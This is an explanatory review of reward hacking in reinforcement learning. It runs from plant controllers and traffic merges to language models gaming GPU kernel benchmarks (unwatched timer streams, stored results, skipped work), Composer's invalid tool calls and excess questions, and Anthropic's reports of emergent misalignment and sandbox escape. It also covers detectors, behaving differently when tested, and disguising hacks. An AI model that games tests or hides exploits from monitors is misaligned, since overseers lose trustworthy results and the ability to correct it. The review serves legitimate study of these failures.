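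| Velocity | Gain | Consumption | Basic fatigue | Total cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 300 | 304 to 904 |
| 50 | 50 | 105 | 61 | 165 to 287 |
| 70 | 50 | 233 | 42 | 274 to 358 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,697 | 0 | 2,697 |

Gu is right that the default reward doesn't lead the agent to the setpoint. With the gain at 50 and the same fatigue factor, raising the velocity from 50 to 70 increases the total cost. But the agent can't maximise the reward just by cutting consumption. Turning both controls down to zero saves about 100 units of consumption and adds at least 239 units of fatigue cost. Hein and colleagues deliberately designed this trade-off between consumption and fatigue.

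The two papers also differ on what the setpoint is for. Hein and colleagues compare it to the load that customers demand from a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine, so the agent has to cope with it but the velocity doesn't have to match it. Gu treats it as the target for the velocity. The default reward therefore fails Gu's objective, but it isn't clear that it fails its designers' objective.

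Gu's replacement reward is

r = −[((setpoint − velocity) / 10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × fatigue].

The first term usually dominates when the velocity is far from 70, and the other two matter more once it is close. Gu also argues against using the error alone, because an agent with no penalty for effort might swing its controls between extremes. The new formula also weights fatigue and consumption equally, whereas the original reward counted fatigue three times as much. An engineer who cares about wear might not want that change.

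With the new reward, the best agents learned to keep the gain at its lowest and the shift at its highest, settings that no one had given them. Gu fixed these settings and let an ordinary PID controller handle the velocity. The hybrid scored −203, compared with −292 for a PID controller with neutral settings. The PID controller reached the target either way, so the improvement came from lower consumption and wear. However, Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best policy never stays at fixed settings, so Gu's solution is probably not the best one for the original task.

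Many of Gu's training runs failed. In one, the velocity went to 100 and stayed there. This earned a very low reward, so the agent had not exploited anything, although the behavior might look like an exotic strategy.

Hein and colleagues mention in passing that some of the real industrial rewards behind their benchmark "had to be adjusted to properly express the optimization goal". This suggests that engineers at Siemens met the problem in practice, but without details of the machines or the behaviour, it is only an anecdote.

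### A suspected flaw in factory scheduling

*Reinforcement Learning as an Improvement Heuristic for Real-World Production Scheduling* (2024) describes an agent that starts with a sequence of factory jobs and improves it by repeatedly swapping two of them. The researchers suspected that their reward would discourage swaps that temporarily made the schedule worse, even if they led to a better one later, but this flaw turned out not to matter much.

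They therefore began with a different reward from earlier work, which gave zero unless a swap met certain conditions. Their concern was reasonable, but the substitute performed worse in their tests, and they went back to the reward that had worried them. The substitute may have done badly because it was so often zero.

### The dispute over chip floorplanning

Chip designers have to arrange large blocks of circuitry in a small area. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes AlphaChip, a Google system that starts with an empty layout, places one component at a time, and receives a single reward at the end. Google reports that it has used the method for several generations of its AI chips.

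A full evaluation of a layout takes hours, which is too slow for training. Mirhoseini and colleagues (2021), who developed the method, instead used a quick estimate called the proxy cost. It is a weighted sum of the approximate length of the wires, how crowded they are and how densely the components are packed. Engineers want a chip that is fast, uses little power and can be manufactured.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's published code and their own reconstruction of its missing parts in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They found that among layouts with an already low proxy cost, a lower cost poorly predicted the final measurements. Such a proxy can still be useful for rejecting bad layouts, but an agent that keeps lowering it may be optimizing differences that don't matter, much as the stricter reward on TCV improved the simulated error without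 improving the real one.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not trained the agent on other chips first, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. These objections mainly concern whether the critics' agent was as good as Google's. They are less relevant to the correlation, because the proxy cost of a finished layout doesn't depend on the method that produced it. However, the correlation could differ for the more modern chips that Google designs.

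The dispute is about how good the proxy is, and neither side describes an agent that scored well on it by ruining a chip. The agent doesn't control anything while the chip is running. Its layout goes through the usual design process, where engineers and their software measure the properties that the proxy only estimates. A bad layout would waste time, but the engineers could reject it before manufacture.

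### High prices that suit the seller

Pricing algorithms can harm people even if they do exactly what their owners want. Suppose that two shops sell the same product and each has an agent that sets a high or a low price every day. If both prices are high, each shop earns 5 a day, and if both are low, each earns 3. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 8 for one day, after which the rival responds and both prices stay low. (The numbers are invented.)

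With a discount factor γ, keeping the price high is worth 5 / (1 − γ) in total, and undercutting is worth 8 + 3γ / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, these come to 50 and 35, so an agent does better by keeping the price high. This holds whenever γ is at least 0.6, though at exactly 0.6 the two are equal. The agents don't need to agree or be able to communicate, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

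*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested whether agents would learn to do this through trial and error, using a simulated market with simple RL agents that could not communicate. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one agent cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The survey calls this algorithmic collusion.

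Field evidence is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's pricing. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had apparently adopted the software. That fits the simulations, but the data don't show whether the software used RL or had learned to retaliate.

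The high prices are not reward hacking by the definition used here, because the shop wanted profit, the reward measured profit and the agent increased it. Buyers would still call the result unacceptable, and so might a competition authority. In the Alibaba auctions, the researchers deliberately made the agents take account of each other's success, and the platform counted the result as an improvement. But similar consideration for a rival's profits is harmful among sellers who are supposed to compete.

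Sellers and shoppers would also judge other pricing results differently. Liu and colleagues (2019) used RL to set real prices on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. During a sale, they compared 500 luxury products priced by an agent with 2,000 similar ones priced by people. The agent's products made a profit per visitor, while the others made a loss because people had cut prices below cost to clear the stock. The agent did better for a seller who wanted profit, but profit per visitor may have been the wrong measure for one who mainly needed to clear stock. Shoppers were better off with the prices that people had set.

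## Do stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more?

In many published industrial cases, the companies gave their agents little to control. Engineers can later retrain such an agent with a larger network, connect more sensors or let it adjust the equipment in finer steps. A stronger agent usually gets closer to the best policy for the stated reward, so the upgrade helps only if people want that policy. This is true even if the reward has worked so far, which makes it tempting to leave unchanged.

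### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this question systematically in four simulated tasks. For each task, they defined a true reward, trained agents on flawed versions of it and scored the agents with the true reward.

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river.

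The researchers built three kinds of flaw into the rewards. A reward with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with the wrong concept measures something else, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with the wrong scope covers too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

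| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for illness too small | Weights | No | No |
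| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The wrong weights did damage in one of four cases, and the wrong concept did damage in three of four. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that leaving something out of the reward may be worse than giving it the wrong weight.

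Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also tried three other ways of making an agent stronger. On Riverraid, with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised both the flawed and the true reward, then lowered the true one. The table lists this flaw as harmless, but it did harm here.

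In the traffic task, rounding the agent's accelerations less coarsely gave it finer control, which lowered the true reward while the stated reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the agent more accurate information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly, again with no clear change in the stated reward. These two results fit the simple explanation less well, because the stronger agents did not earn more of the reward they were trained on. They still show that monitoring only a controller's stated reward can miss a fall in the true reward.

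### What happened at the merge

The clearest case is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true reward penalised commuting time and acceleration, and the flawed one measured the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one self-driving car is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 27. If it stops, the other 20 stay at 30, and the average over all 21 is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 1/21, or about 5 percent.

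Merging is better than waiting when measured by average commuting time, the opposite of the result for average speed. If the car on the ramp merges, every car takes about 37 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it waits for ten minutes, the average time rises to about a minute, and it keeps rising for as long as the car waits. In the average speed, a stationary car is one zero among many high numbers, however long it has been there.

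The true reward fell suddenly because the agents switched from one strategy to another. There is probably no good compromise between the two, since a car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges anyway delays itself and the traffic behind it.

Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents on the same kind of reward with five random seeds, and the cars again blocked the ramps. The median true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a policy that drives roughly as people do. In the pandemic task, the true reward fell from −12.3 to −29.6. These results confirm that the rewards are hackable, but they don't show whether larger networks hack them more.

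### Are all five cases reward hacking?

In two of the five cases, whether the result counts as a failure depends on how the true objective is defined. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues score this as a failure because restrictions imposed before the public sees many people falling ill may be politically damaging, but a health official might call it an improvement.

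In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true objective. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Pan and colleagues therefore count it as misaligned, though many patients would prefer it. Laidlaw and colleagues nearly reverse the two objectives, treating health as the true one and insulin cost as the flawed one.

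The three traffic cases, or at least the merge case, are harder to dispute because nobody wants a car stuck on a ramp indefinitely.

### Phase transitions

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. At a threshold of capability, the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. They found phase transitions in four of their nine cases.

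This is a problem for pilot projects. Suppose an engineer tests three small agents, sees the true reward improve a little each time, and extrapolates to a network ten times as large. The trend describes how well agents merge, so it provides no information about an agent that doesn't merge. A gradual decline would give some warning, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the overall value levels off before it falls.

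Checking the proxy against the true reward beforehand may not help either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between them early in training and again at the highest proxy reward. It was usually positive both times, including in cases that ended in reward hacking. The exception was average speed at the merge, which had a negative correlation. But even average speed looked like a good proxy when Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation under a policy that drives like a person.

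The same difficulty arises within a single training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, warns that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of intermediate versions offer "limited assurance about the final model". In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on flawed tests. The share of its programs that were actually correct peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, and sustained hacking began only around step 164. Researchers are trying to forecast the onset of hacking before a code training run starts, as in *SimHack* (2026).

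### Can a detector catch the change?

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked, which usually came from a small network. (For average speed at the merge, the trusted network had a single layer of four units.) The detector ran the unknown policy and measured at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. It then used either the average or the range of these differences as a measure of suspicion.

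The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

| Task and flaw | Bad policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
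| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. The best detector differed between tasks, and an engineer would already need examples of bad policies to know which one to use. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of a bad and a good policy, so 81 percent means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies, and they left out the ambiguous ones, which are presumably the hardest.

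Comparing actions can also miss a harmful policy because small differences accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can give slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step and still leave blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual actions alone therefore did not improve on the original policy, but penalising unusual states as well did. A detector for a plant should probably compare temperatures, pressures and numbers of starts as well as commands.

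### Cases where a stronger agent did better

Four of the nine flawed rewards caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving longer and shooting less, although the true objective was the game score, which players normally raise by shooting enemies. Larger networks shot less but steered better, which improved both the flawed reward and the score because they survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Even so, some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without moving.

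Dharna and colleagues describe Minecraft agents at OpenAI that could earn the reward for crafting an item without making it. If an agent clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared there but was useless. One agent, trained on a broad range of human play, relied on this trick and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another, which had first imitated only the opening minutes of human games, avoided this problem. The researchers think an agent that can already make real tools drops the trick because it earns more by using those tools to reach later rewards.

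A fake crafting table blocks access to larger rewards, so a competent agent has a reason to avoid it. The highway agent has no such reason, because stopping a car on the ramp sacrifices nothing that the reward measures.

### An exploit that weaker agents had missed

One standard research task in the dungeon game NetHack is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) reports that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent got a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that.

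The researchers added a second reward. They had a language model compare pairs of the game's text messages and judge which was the better sign of progress, then trained a reward function on its answers. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent), but it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold, then looked for another monster. While the hallucination lasted, monsters looked like other characters. The agent waited without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software then declared the task complete because it checked only which character appeared to be nearby.

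An agent trained on the original reward alone did not find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues think the second reward taught the agent survival skills that it then used to exploit the first. The check had been flawed all along, so the years in which weaker agents failed without exploiting it were not evidence that it was sound.

Greater skill did not make the exploit inevitable, however. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions with little change in meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The method also solved a version of the task that didn't accept success during a hallucination, though less often.

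### Newer results from language models

Most of the newer evidence comes from language models, and it is mixed. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72).

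Telling the general adviser that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Two mid-sized models without safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest models with it, so the protection in the life-coach setting seems to come from safety training rather than size. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of its training, then a sharp rise.

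In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from model size. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward strongly favoured refusing. The rate of reward hacking fell from 42.6 percent in the model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent in the one with 32 billion, but 54.9 percent of the larger model's answers were still worse than before RL. With a better reward, which compared answers with a reference, even the smallest model improved on average, and fixing the reward improved answer quality more than making the model 16 times larger.

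*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. This is limited evidence that stronger models exploit less, because a model may also fail hidden tests through lack of skill. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models did better by a stricter standard, but the undeserved credit they got from a weak grader grew about as fast as it did for small models.

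Training a model with more RL can have a different effect from making it larger. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that RL training for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

### Upgrading an agent on a plant

None of these experiments involved a working plant, and the results are too mixed to predict that a particular upgrade will go wrong. But they suggest that engineers should treat an upgraded agent as a new controller, even if the reward hasn't changed. A good record with the old agent shows only that the reward was adequate for the policies that agent could find. The old agent may have been too weak to exploit a flaw, as one algorithm was in the chiller simulator of Chervonyi and colleagues.

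An upgrade in this sense can be small. An agent gains finer control, as in the traffic experiment, if it can set water temperatures in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees. New sensors give it better observations, as in the pandemic experiment. Upgrading in small steps makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause, but any one step may still cross a threshold.

Engineers also need measurements that are not part of the reward, including worst cases, because averages can hide the problem. In the highway example, the longest wait of any single car would have revealed it immediately. In a building, the equivalent might be the longest time any room spends outside its temperature range, or the most starts by any one chiller.

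The old agent is useful as a reference. In the traffic task, Laidlaw and colleagues penalized departures from its policy, which raised the true reward from −2,280 to −1,150, close to the −930 reached by an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best version of the penalty raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −10.2, when −2.7 was possible. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, and engineers at a plant usually can't calculate it.

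## What do language models do when they are rewarded for working code?

Companies now use RL on a large scale to train language models that write software. The model observes a task and some existing code, and its actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs. A program calculates the reward, usually from tests that run the new code on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. If the code also has to be fast, the reward depends on its measured running time as well.

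The best-documented case is programming for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. A small program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels. Few engineers can write fast ones, so several research groups have tried to automate the work. Many of them use KernelBench, a set of about 250 tasks. In each task, a model receives a working program in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and has to write a faster one that gives the same outputs. The obvious reward is the speed-up,

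r = t_ref / t_new,

where t_ref is the running time of the original program and t_new that of the replacement. A program that takes 6 milliseconds instead of 9 scores 1.5.

Engineers want faster programs with the same outputs, so this formula matches the intended objective much better than energy use does for cooling. Most of the exploits come from how the software measures time and checks outputs.

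### A timer that missed part of the work

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) used RL to train a model on these tasks. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to write programs that put work on additional streams, so the timer could stop while the calculation was still running. For example, if a calculation takes 9 milliseconds and the timer measures only 0.5 of them, the program appears 18 times faster than it is. In the first version of the system, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8 percent) used this exploit, which led to a reported overall speed-up of 18 times without making the calculations any faster.

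Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check examined the result, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users spotted this. Other programs made the problem smaller, for instance by processing fewer items than the task specified. Some stored an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. That answer was wrong for the new input, but it sometimes passed because the check allowed small numerical differences.

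Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream and made the check reject placeholders. Their prompt also forbids using stored results or changing problem sizes, but they found that instructions alone could not solve the timing problem. When the reward jumps, a second language model compares the new code with a database of known hacks. Any speed-up above 3x must also be reproduced on another GPU. This rules out measurement flukes but not exploits, because a program that does work the timer doesn't measure will do so on any GPU.

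The published system has an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. A few very large values, up to 120, raise the average. Some of these large speed-ups are real. For example, one task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. The original program multiplies every entry, including the zeros. The model's program only multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which is 64 times faster and, by basic matrix algebra, gives the same answer.

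### Reward without a new kernel

Instead of tampering with the timer, a model can write a program that calls the code it was supposed to replace. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which also describes RL training, lists six types of hack. Some programs call the standard library. Others include a custom kernel that copies data unchanged, produces a result that the program ignores, or never runs. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), another RL project, points out that a copy of the original program passes the correctness check with a speed-up of about 1, so a model can easily collect reward without learning to write kernels.

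A common training method can make this worse. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training signal for each attempt is

a = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a signal of 1. If only one succeeds, it gets about 3.9. On a task that is too hard for the model, the only successful attempt may well be a hack, and training then reinforces it strongly.

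*Kevin* (2025) describes a small model that often copied the original program. The researchers switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, but it still avoided the hard part of some tasks. When it was supposed to merge several operations into one kernel, it merged the simple ones and left the one that required the most computation in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

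*CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the raw speed-up with a reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3, depending on correctness and performance, because some operations are much easier to speed up than others. The fixed reward levels should also reduce the incentive for extreme exploits, since a false 100-fold speed-up earns no more than a real one that reaches the top level, although it still earns the full 3 if nobody detects it.

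### Sakana AI's correction

These exploits don't require RL. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its "AI CUDA Engineer", which it said could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. The system used evolutionary search, which leaves the language models unchanged. The models write variations on earlier programs, and the system keeps the fastest correct ones.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article with a later update, reports that Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Outsiders then failed to confirm the published speed-ups. The company admitted that the system had also found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologised and promised to revise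 its paper.

In the September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they judged to be flawed. Some false speed-ups had reached 50 to 120 times.

In some of the flawed tasks, the correct output hardly changes between inputs, or is so small that rounding errors can dominate it. A program can then skip part of the calculation and still pass, and a better timer would not detect this. CUDA-L1's average speedup covers all 250 KernelBench tasks, so it may also include gains from skipped calculations.

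Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions. Their system's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on this benchmark. The speed-up of 57 times that Sakana AI originally announced for multiplying by a diagonal matrix is still plausible, given the shortcut that CUDA-L1 found.

### How often agents try it

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *SOL-ExecBench*. At NVIDIA, they had language-model agents optimise 235 kernels in rounds, with each round building on the best earlier programs. This was again search, not RL. Automatic checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent) for reward hacking.

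| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a stream the timer does not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest category, lower precision, is also the most debatable because it is a legitimate way to speed up many calculations. Lin and colleagues allow it in some tasks if the results stay within tight tolerances. Without this category, the share is about 8 percent. This does not show that these agents cheated less than CUDA-L1's model, because the 32.8 percent there refers to one exploit in one program per task, before the researchers had fixed the timer.

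NVIDIA's researchers also calculate the shortest time physically possible for each task:

T = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second).

In one example, moving 126 megabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so 0.06 is the lower limit on the runtime. If the timer shows 0.03 milliseconds, either the program has skipped work or the limit is wrong. The limit can be wrong because it is calculated from the size of the data and not its content, so a valid shortcut like the one for diagonal matrices could look impossibly fast. An exploit with a runtime above the limit would also go unnoticed.

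Researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking with both written rules and better measurement. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that stored their first answer because the test reused the same input. The researchers added rules against hacking to every agent's prompt. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside the full software that would use it and keeps the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't alter, so this method doesn't depend on the agent following a rule.

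### Training on live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on the reactions of people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user. They collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions, turn users' reactions into rewards, update the model, test it and release it, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the proportion of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

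The training also produced two exploits. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. In one exploit, Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. For illustration, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. With a 30 percent chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an invalid call is better. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

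The other exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like helpful behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Programmers want questions when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. The engineers noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen sharply, and they changed the reward.

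Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users object when the model doesn't help them. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. Users probably do object to useless answers, but those who each received one reasonable-looking question had little reason to complain. The engineers caught the excess of questions by watching a statistic.

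A drop in activity can also be an improvement. Cursor had earlier used live RL on Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code. Cursor reports that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model is rewarded for passing the program's tests after rewriting it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Both methods defeated the purpose of the task, because a feature that nobody has written yet has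 no traces to recover, though they might help a programmer who had deleted a feature by accident.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Engineers can fix an exploit once they find it, but a long training run may be mostly wasted by then. *SimHack* tries to forecast the onset of hacking, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

The researchers trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In most of the 325 runs, the weaker check was a testing function the model could write itself. In the other runs, the check covered only the examples shown in the prompt, so a program could check for those inputs and return stored answers.

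SimHack does not simulate the language model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. It draws a batch of attempts from them and then updates each probability in a way that is roughly

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β.

Here α strengthens or weakens an existing behaviour, and β lets a hack on one problem make hacks on others more likely. The simulator learns both from real training runs.

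After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the median onset of hacking for the larger model in eight training set-ups. The average error was 11.3 percent. Forecasting from five real runs of each set-up gave an average error of 23.5 percent, because the onset varies a lot between identical runs. One set-up had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never became dominant in it. Without that set-up, the average errors are about 13 and 27 percent.

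A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2 percent chance. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking. The researchers suggest that when the hard problems come last, correct answers become too rare to compete with hacks.

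Researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems without hacking. Reordering the problems doesn't remove the loophole, however. The forecasts also cover only hacks that a detector can already recognise, in small models with two known loopholes.

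### Hacking that spreads beyond the task

RL changes the model itself, so a model that learns to exploit one task can carry the habit over to others, whereas an evolutionary search that finds an exploit produces one bad program. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) reports broader misalignment after reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the problem in the company's own training, as well as a later experiment.

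In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company changed the training environments and restarted from a version saved before this behaviour appeared.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

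The researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. They then tested it in simulated situations outside its training. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several public Claude models.

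The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. RL in general is a less likely cause, because the public models had also gone through it, though with better-checked environments. But training only on hackable environments is far from normal, and another language model simulated the results of all the model's actions. Anthropic also reports that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. It suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to real incidents in which its models entered outside computer systems, but it does not think they were the only cause.

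### What a fusion controller could not know

The agent on TCV could not have predicted that the physicists would object to how it used the coils. A language model, however, has usually been trained on a lot of text about programming, including what tests and timers are for. NVIDIA's researchers and the CUDA-L1 team use language models to recognise hacks in other models' code. Much of the relevant knowledge is therefore available to the model, but the reward doesn't make the model use it.

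This lets engineers state the rule in words, which they can't do with a plant controller, but CUDA-L1's timing exploit shows that they can't rely on it. A model that can recognise a hack may also learn to hide one. *SimHack* warns that adding a hack detector to the reward can teach models to disguise their hacking. For a similar reason, Anthropic tries not to base rewards on its models' written reasoning.

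Language models are also harder to test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. It might then behave differently than with a real user. The network on TCV had no way to detect a test, so engineers could feed it recorded measurements and see which voltages it would output.

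## How do experts tell a harmful exploit from a useful discovery?

Engineers can feed a plant controller any measurements they like and see how it responds, but they can't use the reward to determine whether the response makes sense. People have to judge that using domain knowledge, and they may approve a policy that is slowly ruining a machine or reject a better way of running it because it looks strange.

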